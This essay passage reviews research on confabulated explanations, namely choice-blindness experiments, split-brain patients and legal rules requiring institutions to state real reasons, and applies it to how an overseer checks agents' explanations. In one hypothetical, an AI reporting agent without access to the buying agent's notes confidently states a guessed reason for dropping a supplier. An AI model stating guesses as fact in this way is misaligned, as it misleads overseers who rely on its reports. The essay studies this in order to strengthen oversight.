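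The researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked. The others noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at once. The total was at most 26%, even counting every swap they said afterwards that they had noticed. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but they noticed swaps between dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between similar ones.

The researchers first asked general questions, such as whether anything about the experiment had seemed odd. They then asked everyone who had not yet voiced any suspicion to imagine an experiment in which faces were secretly swapped. Of the people who had missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed. After that, the researchers revealed the trick and asked whether people had noticed anything like it.

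Some explanations were clearly false, because they mentioned a feature that only the swapped-in face had. Others described the original choice, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. Many were too general to classify, because they mentioned features that every face has, such as a nose. Independent raters found that people explained the swapped faces with as much emotion, detail and certainty as the faces they had chosen. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those explanations.

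In 2006, Johansson and colleagues looked for subtler differences in a new set of explanations from 80 people. The experimenter encouraged some participants to talk for up to a minute, by nodding and asking follow-up questions, in case longer answers revealed more. The researchers compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of swapped ones. They counted types of words and used latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that compares the meaning of texts. They found very few differences.

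This similarity does not make people's explanations of their real choices false, because a true explanation and a false one can use the same words in the same tone. In the 2005 paper, Johansson and colleagues considered a more radical interpretation, that confabulation is normal and truthful explanations are the exception that has to be argued for. But Morris and colleagues' participants, who explained choices they had really made, were often accurate. The similarity is a better reason not to judge an explanation by how confident or detailed it sounds.

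### Jam, tea and moral opinions

People rarely have to explain why they prefer one stranger's face to another. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) moved the procedure to a supermarket in the Swedish city of Lund. Posing as consultants checking the quality of the shop's jam and tea, they asked 180 shoppers to taste two jams and smell two teas, and to pick a favorite of each. Each jar was divided in the middle and had a lid at both ends, so the experimenter could switch the contents by turning it over. Shoppers then took a second sample of what was presented as their favorite and explained why they liked it better.

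Shoppers noticed about 14% of the swaps at once. The total rises to about a third if it includes shoppers who later said they had noticed, or who remarked that the sample now tasted or smelled different, for example stronger or sweeter. Shoppers noticed fewer than half of the swaps by any of these measures even when the samples were cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, or mango-scented and aniseed-scented tea.

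In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg applied the method to moral opinions, with a survey that secretly changed people's answers. They reported that moral attitudes could reverse moments after people announced them. This result is more troubling than the one with jam, because people usually expect to have reasons for their moral views. In later studies, however, people were more likely to notice a change to an opinion they held strongly.

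### Did people notice and keep quiet?

In 2006, the psychologists Moore and Haggard suggested that some participants might notice a swap but say nothing because they feel awkward about contradicting the experimenter. Hall and colleagues replied that shoppers had little reason to hide that a second spoonful tasted different. They had also revealed the trick before asking whether anyone had noticed it, which should have encouraged people to say they had noticed even if they hadn't. Many shoppers seemed astonished. Those who missed a swap were also just as confident in their choice as those whose jam was not swapped.

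Hall and colleagues promised half of the shoppers the product they chose as a gift, expecting this to make them more alert. With jam, the promise made no difference. With tea, shoppers promised a gift caught only 20% of the swaps, compared with 46% for the others. The researchers suggest that the gift may have made people less willing to complain, but they think it more likely that some shoppers without a gift claimed to notice swaps they had missed.

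Grassi and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran two experiments to find out how many people notice a swap without reporting it, which they call covert detection. In the first, 41 people looked at 30 pairs of color photographs and chose the one in each pair that they thought had scored higher in a photography competition. Eight times, the computer then showed them the other photograph for five seconds and asked them to explain their choice. After the last pair, the researchers told everyone that some photographs had been swapped and asked them to mark the swapped pairs on a sheet showing all 30. The second experiment was similar, but 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women's faces.

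| | Color photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Swaps marked on the sheet afterwards | 84% | 43% |
| Of the swaps not reported at the time, share marked afterwards | 83% | 29% |
| Swaps neither reported nor marked | 7% | 26% |
| Unswapped pairs wrongly marked | 3% | 9% |

Ten people in the first experiment never reported a swap, but they marked the swapped pairs about as accurately as everyone else. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they had not chosen. One participant responded to the first two swaps by saying things like "Huh? I did not choose that", and then explained the choice anyway.

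The sheet is imperfect evidence that people noticed the swaps at the time. Someone who had chosen a lake and then explained a bridge might remember both, but realize only after hearing about the swaps that they did not match. Grassi and colleagues accept that such later inferences could have affected the results. Their best evidence comes from asking people, before revealing anything, only whether they had noticed anything special about the experiment. Thirty of the 41 mentioned the swaps, including at least three of the ten who had said nothing during the task.

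The experiment with faces gives weaker support. People marked only 29% of the swaps they had not reported, although this is well above the 9% of unswapped pairs they marked by mistake. The sheet was a poor test here because strangers' faces are hard to remember. People marked only about half of even the swaps they had reported aloud a few minutes earlier. They may therefore have noticed many of the unmarked swaps and then forgotten them.

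The researchers also measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In both experiments, pupils were wider after a swap than after an unswapped choice, even when the person did not report the swap. With faces, they were wider even after swaps that people neither reported nor marked. But pupils might respond to a mismatch the person is unaware of. Another team, which included Johansson and Hall, had found the same widening in 2023 and attributed it to mental effort, not awareness.

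Brain scans leave a similar ambiguity. In *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, Vogel (2024) reports scanning 57 people while they silently explained their choices. Brain areas involved in understanding other people and in monitoring memories were more active when people explained a swapped choice, having not reported the swap, than when they explained a real one. Vogel suggests that a true memory of the choice may conflict with a false belief about it. If so, some trace of the real choice survives, but the scans cannot show whether the person could have reported it.

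### How far the objection reaches

Grassi and colleagues estimate that people noticed about two-thirds of the swaps they did not report (135 of 206). But 115 of those 135 involved color photographs. The 2005 experiment used black-and-white faces, and it differed from the newer experiments in other ways that could have affected what people noticed or said.

In the 2005 experiment, people held the swapped card, which they seemed to have just watched the experimenter pass to them. Such strong evidence could persuade them that they had misremembered. A wrong picture on a screen is easier to blame on a software fault or a mistaken key press. But using a computer does not by itself make people notice more swaps. In an earlier computer version by Johansson and colleagues, with five swapped faces per person, people noticed only 32% of the swaps, including those they mentioned afterwards.

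The number of swaps probably matters more. Grassi's participants saw eight each, compared with three in 2005, and in both experiments they became more likely to report a swap as the experiment went on. Only 10 of the 41 people who saw color photographs reported the first swap, though 31 later marked it on the sheet. Some said they had waited until they were sure. During the sixth swap, one said that they had doubted themselves before but were now very certain.

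The two teams also questioned people differently. Both revealed the swaps and then asked people whether they had noticed. In the 2005 study, only those who said yes, or who had already voiced a suspicion, then looked through the pictures for swapped ones, whereas Grassi's team had everyone do this. A few more people in the 2005 study might have recognized a swapped face if they had looked. But most people in that study said they hadn't noticed, even though saying yes would have made them look more observant. In Grassi's experiments, nearly everyone said they had noticed.

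A field experiment also suggests that many people really do miss swaps made in person. In Sauerland (2014), *This is the person you selected*, pedestrians picked someone out of a line-up, and researchers later presented a different person as their choice. At the time, 68% did not report the change, and 40% still had not reported it by the end of a later questionnaire. So about two in five of those who did not report it at first may have noticed, while the rest apparently did not.

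Grassi and colleagues call their evidence of covert detection conclusive, and it is very strong for color photographs on a screen. They acknowledge that the evidence may not fully apply to experiments that use sleight of hand, though they see no good reason why covert detection should be unique to computers. Covert detection probably explains some of the unreported switches in 2005, but it is unlikely to explain most of them.

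### Why someone might accept a swap

Accepting a swap can be quite reasonable. Suppose a participant feels sure that she chose the other card, but knows that she gets this feeling by mistake in one choice out of 20. Suppose also that a real swap would always produce the feeling. Then

P(swap, given the feeling) = P(swap) ÷ (P(swap) + P(no swap) × 1/20).

If she thinks that only one card in 1,000 gets swapped, the chance that hers was swapped is about 2%, and she should conclude that she has misremembered. If she thinks the experimenter mixes up one card in 20, the chance is about 51%, and she has good reason to speak up.

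Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, tested whether people's trust in the experimenter affects them in this way. They showed 77 students pairs of faces on a computer, with a button for saying "I chose the other card". Partway through, most of the students saw a fake Windows error and went to get help from an actor playing a researcher. He confidently fixed the problem for some students and admitted to others he lacked the skills. At the next swap, 44% of those who met the incompetent researcher pressed the button, compared with 11% of those who met the competent one and 13% of those who saw no error.

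The effect faded by the last swap. In two more experiments, one with 41 students and one with 442 people online, the researchers hinted at competence or incompetence before the task began. Again, people who expected incompetence reported more swaps at first, but the difference soon disappeared. They also pressed the button slightly more often when there was no swap, so they may have become more willing to complain, not just better at noticing.

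In an online experiment with 200 people, Vogel told some of them in advance to look for the swaps. They missed 24% of the swaps, while people who had no warning missed 58%. Johansson and colleagues had predicted in 2005 that most people would catch the swaps if they were looking for them, and most did. The people told to look had no reason to keep quiet out of politeness, so they probably missed most of that 24% because they really didn't notice the swap, or because they had barely told the two faces apart in the first place.

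Remington and colleagues (2024), in *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people*, also tested whether social pressure keeps people from reporting swaps. Earlier research suggests that autistic people are less likely to go along with others' opinions, so if social pressure keeps people quiet, autistic people should report more swaps than non-autistic people. The methods section lists 18 autistic and 32 non-autistic adults, although the abstract gives smaller numbers. Both groups reported few of the five swaps, at similar rates, and the researchers conclude that social pressure does not explain choice blindness.

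That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The groups were small, and the researchers note that both reported so few swaps that a difference between them would have been hard to detect. Participants also answered by ticking boxes on a laptop, which may have put little social pressure on either group. Most of Grassi's silent participants thought the swaps were part of the task and did not report feeling pressure, and autistic participants could think the same.

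### A readiness to explain

People who accept a swap and explain it may be doing different things. Some have not noticed the swap, and if they sincerely give a false reason for their original choice, they are confabulating. Others know they chose the other picture but give a reason because someone asked for one. That reason is technically a pretext, though they may not mean to mislead anyone. Still others decide the new option is fine and explain why they like it now. They resemble Swati, Bortolotti's shopper, who took "why?" as a request to defend her choice.

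The instructions in Grassi's first experiment may have encouraged this last response. People were guessing which photograph had scored higher, so they could sincerely say what judges might admire in either one. Some also said the two pictures were so similar that their choice had been nearly random.

If many people noticed the swap and explained the choice anyway, the problem is less that they lack self-knowledge than that they readily supply a reason when asked. Grassi's silent participants could have said "I didn't choose that", and the researchers got better answers from them just by asking a different question. The parity standard requires AI systems to explain themselves only as well as people do. That standard would be lower if it were based on what people usually say than if it were based on what they can say when someone makes it easy to object.

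The director's wording could make a difference. "Why did you choose supplier B?" presupposes that the manager chose B, just as the experimenters' question presupposed that the participant had chosen the swapped picture. It would be better to ask the manager which supplier they chose before showing them the file, and to warn them that the file may contain mistakes. Marchant's results suggest that the warning would help, at least for a while. If the manager does not remember the choice at all, a better question will not recover the reason, and the director would need a record made at the time.

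The percentages in these experiments are not estimates of how often managers explain decisions they did not make, because the experimenters chose options that people had little reason to remember. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of the swaps. In another, people caught nearly all changes to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam. A manager who had dealt with a supplier for years would probably notice if a file named the wrong one, but might not notice a swap between two unfamiliar bidders for a small order.

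### Coming to prefer the option one defended

Accepting a swap can also affect what people choose later. In 2014, Johansson and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces and then showed people the same pairs again. People who had accepted a swap became more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected. Remington and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Strandberg and colleagues in which a similar change in political attitudes lasted up to a week. Vogel found the shift both in people who did not know about the swaps and in people who had been told to look for them.

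People can also turn against something they chose. In another of Vogel's experiments, 80 people selected faces by dragging a cursor. The computer sometimes pushed the cursor off course and moved the chosen face to where the cursor ended up. When this happened, people got the face they wanted but had apparently made the wrong movement, and they rejected the face 59% of the time. When they saw the pair again, they were much less likely to choose that face.

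Part of the shift after a swap may come from weak preferences rather than the swap itself. Someone who only slightly prefers one face is less likely to notice a swap and more likely to choose differently the second time, even without a swap. Comparing people who missed a swap with people who noticed it would therefore exaggerate the effect. It is safer to compare all the swapped pairs with all the unswapped ones. Remington and colleagues did so and found no significant difference, though their study was small. Grassi and colleagues think the results could arise because some people change their minds during the task and then partly forget their first choice.

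These experiments also do not show whether people shift because they gave a reason or just because they believe they made the choice. The difference matters to philosophers who argue that stated reasons are valuable because they regulate what people do later. It also affects how an overseer should check an explanation. A manager who wrongly says they dropped a supplier for late deliveries may start dropping suppliers for that reason. A director who checked the explanation only against the manager's later decisions would then find it accurate, even though it was false of the original decision.

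## When the part that speaks did not make the decision: split-brain patients

In the choice blindness experiments, people explained choices they had not made. Some people who have had brain surgery for epilepsy have explained choices they did make, but the part of the brain that gave the explanation apparently had no information about the reasons for them. That part was in much the same position as a spokesperson explaining another department's decision.

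### Showing each half of the brain a different picture

The corpus callosum is the largest bundle of nerve fibers connecting the two halves, or hemispheres, of the brain. When other treatments fail to control someone's epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut it to stop seizures from spreading between the hemispheres. They usually leave several smaller connections in place. Afterwards, these "split-brain" patients seem surprisingly normal. Marinsek and Gazzaniga (2016), in *A Split-Brain Perspective on Illusionism*, write that the patients hold conversations, move in a coordinated way, report feeling no different and often keep a job.

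The effects show up in tests that use the brain's crossed wiring. When a person stares at a dot, anything to the right of it goes to the left hemisphere, and anything to the left goes to the right hemisphere. Each hemisphere also controls the fine movements of the opposite hand, while speech usually depends on the left hemisphere alone. Researchers can therefore send a picture to only one hemisphere by flashing it to one side of the dot, too briefly for the person to look at it directly. In most people the corpus callosum then passes the information to the other hemisphere.

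The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga began testing split-brain patients in the early 1960s. In *Interview with Michael Gazzaniga* (2011), he recalls that his first patient, W.J., could name things flashed on either side before the operation. A month afterward, W.J. could not describe things flashed on the left, but he could point to them.

### The chicken and the shovel

The best-known false explanation came from a patient called P.S. *A Divided Mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) describes him as a right-handed boy whose surgeon cut the whole corpus callosum in January 1976. His right hemisphere could not produce speech, but it handled language better than that of any earlier split-brain patient. The researchers questioned it by flashing the key word of a question on the left, and P.S. spelled his answers in Scrabble letters, mostly with his left hand. When they asked this way what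 job he would pick, he spelled "automobile race", but when they asked him aloud soon afterwards, he said he would be a draftsman.

In the famous test, the researchers flashed a picture of a chicken's claw on the right, so that it reached P.S.'s left hemisphere, and a snow scene on the left, so that it reached his right hemisphere. They then asked him to point to the pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken, which matched the claw, and his left hand pointed to a shovel, which matched the snow.

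The experimenter asked why he had chosen them. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* quotes his answer, which began "Oh, that's simple." He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

P.S. gave both explanations as plain facts, though the one for the chicken was true and the one for the shovel was apparently false. The researchers had good reason to think they knew why his left hand chose the shovel, because they had flashed the snow themselves. If they had flashed a beach instead, the hand would presumably have pointed to something else. They also had reason to think he could not talk about the snow, since in the Scrabble trials he could never name the words flashed on the left. Unlike the earlier studies, this experiment combines a choice the person really made with a fairly clear view of what caused it.

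### Written commands

Researchers have also flashed written commands to the right hemisphere. Marinsek and Gazzaniga describe a patient who stood up after being commanded to and, when asked, said he was thirsty and wanted a drink. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Our Divided Brain* describes a patient who was given the command "Walk" and said he was going into the house to get a Coke. These stories are similar enough that they could describe the same incident. *Experiments With Subjects Who Have Had Their Corpus Callosum Severed*, a university course page, describes a patient who laughed after the command "Laugh" and told the experimenters, "you guys are really something."

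Some of these remarks are not clearly confabulations. One patient, whose right hemisphere received the word "smile" and whose left received "face", drew a smiling face. When the experimenter asked why, he replied, "What do you want, a sad face?" That sounds more like a joking defence of the drawing than a report of what caused it. Another patient, L.B., gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to pictures flashed to his right hemisphere. When the experimenter questioned his third thumbs-down in a row, he said, "Guess I'm antisocial." The word "guess" suggests that he knew he was speculating. The thirsty patient is a better example of confabulation, because he named a definite intention that apparently had nothing to do with why he stood up.

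The wording of the question seems to have mattered. When researchers asked patients what they had seen on the left, the patients typically said "nothing", which accurately described what they could put into words. They invented stories when they were asked "why did you do that?" Gazzaniga says his team had studied these patients for many years before thinking to ask that question.

### The interpreter

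Gazzaniga and LeDoux concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a mechanism that makes up explanations for whatever the person does, including actions that began in the right hemisphere. Gazzaniga sets out the theory in *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998). He thinks the interpreter always looks for order and reasons, even when there are none, and that this is useful because someone who knows why an event happened can cope better if it happens again.

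Some of his evidence does not depend on what patients say. In one experiment, a light appeared at the top of a screen 80% of the time and at the bottom 20% of the time, in random order, and people had to guess where it would appear next. The best strategy is to guess "top" every time, which is right 80% of the time. People instead looked for a pattern and were right only 68% of the time. That is the score one would expect from someone who guesses "top" on a random 80% of the trials:

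0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

When researchers tested the hemispheres of split-brain patients separately, the right hemisphere used the better guessing strategy. The left hemisphere produced many more false memories than the right.

These results support a difference between the hemispheres, but the spoken explanations do not show that the left hemisphere has a special mechanism for explaining behavior. In most patients only the left hemisphere can talk, so any spoken explanation, true or false, has to come from there. Nisbett and Wilson's older theory, that people explain their behavior by looking for a plausible cause, would also predict what P.S. said. He knew about the claw and could see the shovel, and a dirty chicken shed plausibly links the two.

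### How much evidence there is

Most of the detailed findings in this research come from a small group of patients, although de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, counted 2,848 publications on the subject. The patients also differ from one another, for example in how many connections their surgeons cut. Myers (1984) notes that years of epilepsy may also have changed how their brains work.

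The command trials depend on an even smaller group, because patients can obey a written command only if their right hemisphere can read it. Gazzaniga now says that his first three cases were unusual in this respect and that most people's right hemispheres cannot handle even rudimentary language. P.S. was more unusual still, and LeDoux and colleagues warned that his case showed only what can exist, which may differ from what normally does.

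The evidence on explanations is also mainly anecdotal. The accounts of the shovel, the drink and the Coke include memorable quotations, but not how many times the researchers asked for a reason or how often the patient said "I don't know". A book could contain the same three stories whether a patient confabulated in 3 trials out of 40 or in all 40.

A recent example has the same weakness. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, asked a patient called TJ to copy patterns with colored cubes. She could not do it with her right hand, and said something was wrong with her vision. She then copied most of the patterns quickly with her left hand. Switching hands was a rough counterfactual test of her explanation, since poor eyesight should have affected both hands. But the researchers call the observation anecdotal, and she had tried only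 twice with her right hand.

### Does the speaking hemisphere really lack access?

The usual reading of the shovel story assumes that nothing about the snow scene reached the part of P.S.'s brain that controlled his speech. Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, cast doubt on that assumption for split-brain patients in general. They tested two patients whose scans confirmed that surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. As in earlier work, neither could compare pictures on opposite sides of the dot. But both could report where a picture was and what it showed, well above chance, wherever it appeared and whether they answered aloud or with either hand. This was also true when they were confident of their answers. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but does not create two conscious perceivers.

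Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) argue that the two hemispheres might instead pass each other hints, which researchers call cross-cueing. Gazzaniga had noticed this in an early patient, N.G., when he flashed colored lights on her left. If the light was green, she might guess "red" aloud. Her right hemisphere had received the green light and could hear the wrong answer, and after a twitch she would change her guess. Jarrett (2017) points out in *Looks like we're going to have to re-write the textbooks* that Pinto's patients had their operations many years before the tests, so they had plenty of time to learn to do this.

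Researchers from both sides, including Pinto and Volz, joined de Haan in writing a 2020 review. They agreed that the evidence could not settle whether these patients have one consciousness or two. They also suggested that patients who said they saw "nothing" on the left may have seen something they could not identify or name.

Since then, Bekir, Gazzaniga and colleagues have tested four patients in Germany. Surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum in three of them and left about a centimeter intact at the back in the fourth, BT. The table shows how many answers each patient got right.

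| Task | BT (1 cm left) | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers appear on the right | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Say how many fingers appear on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| Show where a touch was, using the same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Show where a touch was, using the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
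| Name an object in the right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Name an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

Most of these counts are very small. NR named three out of five correctly, and the researchers treat this as a failure because the score fell just short of statistical significance. That is weak evidence that he could not do the task. TJ's touch results are much stronger. She could find the place perfectly with the hand the researchers had touched, but could not pass the information to the other hand.

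BT did almost as well as someone with an intact brain. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander and colleagues report brain scans consistent with this result. Activity in BT's two hemispheres was still coordinated, whereas complete cuts severely disrupted the coordination. Time may have helped, since the researchers tested BT about six years after his operation, and some similar patients tested by others within months of surgery did have deficits.

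Some of the German patients with complete cuts also took a version of Pinto's test while a camera tracked their eyes. They showed no sign of unified control, according to a conference abstract in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026). At the same session, de Haan defended the 2017 findings, but said only that the surgery does not "necessarily" create two conscious agents. More patients could help settle the matter, but surgeons now rarely perform the full operation, and in the University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017), Pinto describes the patients as "rapidly decreasing in numbers".

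To judge a patient's explanation, an overseer needs to know whether the relevant information reached the part that gave it, not how many minds the patient has. The German results suggest that the information often doesn't get there after a complete cut, while Pinto's suggest that some of it does in some patients. If P.S. did have a faint impression of the snow, his story about the chicken shed would still be false, but it would be a weaker example of someone explaining a choice without any access to its cause.

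### What this implies for people with intact brains

Gazzaniga thinks the interpreter works in everyone, but his evidence for this is weaker. For example, he cites brain scans showing that healthy people used parts of the left frontal lobe when they recalled false memories. This fits the theory but does not test whether healthy people explain their own decisions correctly.

The patients show that a person can fluently give a reason for an action without having the information needed to explain it or noticing that anything is missing. But this isn't evidence that people with intact brains usually do the same. Their hemispheres share information that P.S.'s apparently could not, and Morris and colleagues found that people often know which considerations they weighed. Separate experiments on people with intact brains show that they can also miss causes of their choices, such as an item's position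 on a table.

### Spokespeople without access

In the 2011 interview, Gazzaniga compares a person to a group, saying that "each of us is a multiagent system" whose output has to come from a single mouth. A group can also be compared to a person. For example, a press officer who was absent when the board decided to close a factory may have to explain the decision without having been told the reason for it.

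Suppose the purchasing department has a buying agent, which ends contracts, and a reporting agent, which answers the director's questions. The buying agent drops the bracket supplier because a rival charges less, and records that reason in its notes. The reporting agent can see that the contract ended and that deliveries were late, but not the buying agent's notes. If it tells the director that the firm dropped the supplier for late deliveries, it has done what P.S. did with the shovel, linking a result it can see to the most plausible cause it can see.

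The cases are alike only in who has access to what information. This similarity does not show that press officers or AI agents will make up an explanation when they don't know the real one, and AI agents would have to be tested to find out how often they do. A press officer knows that she missed the meeting, whereas P.S. seems not to have known that he was missing anything. She can say "I'll find out", so she has less excuse than he did for stating a guess as fact.

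Nobody could reconnect P.S.'s hemispheres, but the firm can let the reporting agent read the buying agent's notes, or send the director's question straight to the buying agent. The notes may leave out the reason, however, or give a false one that the reporting agent would then repeat.

The split-brain researchers knew which hemisphere had received each picture before they asked for a reason. The director can therefore take a similar precaution by checking the department's access logs, which should show whether the reporting agent opened the buying agent's notes before it answered. If it did not, the director should treat "late deliveries" as a guess based on the delivery log, however confident it sounds.

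## What human institutions are required to say, and whether it is true

The purchasing director can choose what the department must say about its decisions. Courts and regulators have had to make the same choice for human institutions, and some of their rules come closer than others to requiring an institution to state the actual causes of a decision.

### Grounds given at the time

In the late 1930s, the managers of Federal Water Service, an American utility company, wanted to reorganize it. While the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering their plans, they bought 12,407 of the company's 159,269 preferred shares. The Commission approved a plan that turned everyone else's preferred shares into stock in the new company, but made the managers give theirs up for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It accepted that they had bought the shares honestly, openly and at a fair price,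 but reasoned that principles laid down by the courts, such as those governing trustees, barred them from profiting.

In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Commission had based an order on a principle that it said the courts had established for company managers. The U.S. Supreme Court found that the courts had established no such principle. The Commission then argued that managers' control over the timing of a reorganization justified a strict rule. The justices refused to uphold the order on this basis because the Commission had not relied on it when it acted. They held that a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based." The rule still binds US agencies, and the Supreme Court applied it again in *Calcutt v. FDIC* in 2023.

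*Chenery* in effect requires decision-makers to record their reasons when they decide. If it applied to the purchasing department, and the agents had recorded "late deliveries" as their reason, they could not later defend the decision by citing the rival's lower price, and would have to decide again.

Deciding a case again may change only the explanation. The Commission took the case back, "recast its rationale, and reached the same result," in the words of the U.S. Supreme Court, which upheld the second order in 1947. This was a crude counterfactual test, since the original ground was gone and the outcome stayed the same. That ground may never have mattered, the Commission may have had two sufficient reasons from the start, or it may just have been unwilling to back down.

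Courts seldom try to find out whether officials actually acted for the reasons in the record. *United States v. Morgan*, a 1941 U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned an order by the Secretary of Agriculture setting the maximum rates that market agencies at the Kansas City stockyards could charge. At trial, lawyers questioned him at length about how much of the record he had studied, whom he had consulted, and a memorandum from one of his own officials that he had disregarded. The justices held that he should never have had to answer these questions, because a judge would not have to. So an agency must defend the reasons it wrote down, and courts normally presume that it acted for those reasons.

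Congress and the lower courts are held to a looser standard than agencies. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds laws on grounds that Congress never stated, and that an appeals court can affirm a lower court's judgment even if the opinion gave the wrong reasons. In *Chenery*, the Court defended the rule for lower courts by saying it would be wasteful to send a case back when the appeals court can supply the right legal ground itself. An appeals court cannot do this for an agency's policy judgment, because Congress gave that judgment to the agency. The stricter rule for agencies therefore rests on who is entitled to decide, not on an assumption that officials know their own minds better than judges do.

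### Contrived reasons and honest mistakes

A court may make an exception to the rule against questioning officials and look into their mental processes after "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior," according to the Federalist Society's summary. The best-known recent example concerns the 2020 US census.

In 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But Justia's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) recounts evidence that he began taking steps to add the question a week into his tenure, with no sign that he was considering that law. His staff tried to get other agencies to request the data before settling on voting rights enforcement as the reason.

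The Supreme Court held that neither the Constitution nor the Census Act prohibited the citizenship question, and that Ross had enough evidence to support adding it. He still lost, five to four, because the evidence did not match his explanation, according to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The majority wrote, "Accepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise" (quoted in NWPB's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census*).

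WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* quotes Justice Alito's view that judges had no authority to consider whether Ross's stated reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons." The majority rejected the reason Ross gave, but even it didn't make him state his real one. It sent the matter back to his department, which soon dropped the citizenship question.

Under US employment law, an employer can give a false reason for a decision and still win a discrimination case. When an employee claims discrimination, the employer usually has to give a lawful reason for its decision, which the employee can try to show is a pretext. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a trial judge did not believe the reasons a halfway house gave for firing a Black supervisor, but thought the real reason might have been personal dislike. The Supreme Court held that the supervisor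 did not automatically win. A jury may infer discrimination from a false reason but doesn't have to, because the law prohibits discrimination, not giving false reasons. Federal courts still use this framework, though two justices questioned it in 2025.

Many of these courts also apply an honest-belief rule. Suppose a manager fires a warehouse worker for theft after watching a security video, and the video turns out to show someone else. The stated reason is wrong, but the employer can still win if the manager honestly believed it. The Seventh Circuit, one of the federal appeals courts, requires little more than an honest belief. The Sixth Circuit also requires the employer to have reasonably relied on particular facts it knew at the time.

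This rule protects managers in the position of Sylvia, Bortolotti's shopper who was wrong about the stockings but right about why she chose them. It does little to identify people like Roberto, who is wrong about why he chose. A manager might sincerely cite the video without realizing that he would have given a white worker the chance to explain. A court that looks only for a lie will not find one, so the employee would need other evidence, such as a white worker whom the firm treated better in similar circumstances.

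### The factors actually used

Some rules come much closer to demanding actual causes. Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses someone credit must give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and a lender using a scoring system may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The lender must give the actual reason even if the applicant will not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

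For scoring systems, the commentary allows lenders to identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below other applicants' average. Imagine a lender that requires 200 points:

| Factor | Applicant | Average applicant | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| Time in current job | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Existing debts | 80 | 75 | none |
| Total | 180 | 210 | |

The notice would list time in the current job as the main reason. A counterfactual test gives the same answer. With an average score for that factor, the applicant would have 210 points and get the loan, while an average score for income would give only 185. The test does not always single out one factor. If the applicant had scored 15 points below average on each of two factors and needed 20 more points to pass, raising either score alone to the average would not have changed the decision.

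The regulation also covers loan officers who decide by judgment. The reasons they give must relate to factors in the applicant's record that they actually reviewed. This wording is looser than the definition of an actual cause, because an officer can review a factor that doesn't affect the decision. But a factor that made no difference could hardly be one of the principal reasons.

The EU has a similar rule for automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice decided case C-203/22, in which a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that EU data protection law entitles such a customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula is not enough, but the court suggested that it could be enough to say how far different personal data would have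 changed the result, which is a counterfactual test. If the company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that organizations make using the output of high-risk AI systems, for example in hiring. People seriously affected by such a decision can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision." The Act does not specify whether those elements are the decision's causes or its justification. It set August 2, 2026 as its general starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, which determine what Article 86 covers.

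The two European rules apply only where an automated system is involved, but Regulation B has applied to human loan officers since the 1970s, so the demand for actual causes did not originate with rules for automated systems. The best evidence on whether human institutions meet such demands comes from experiments that use the method Nisbett and Wilson made famous, which is to vary a factor and then read the official reasons.

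### What judges wrote and what moved them

In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal. They based the appeal on the case of Momčilo Perišić, a Yugoslav army chief whom an international tribunal had convicted of aiding war crimes by supporting another army. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help toward the crimes.

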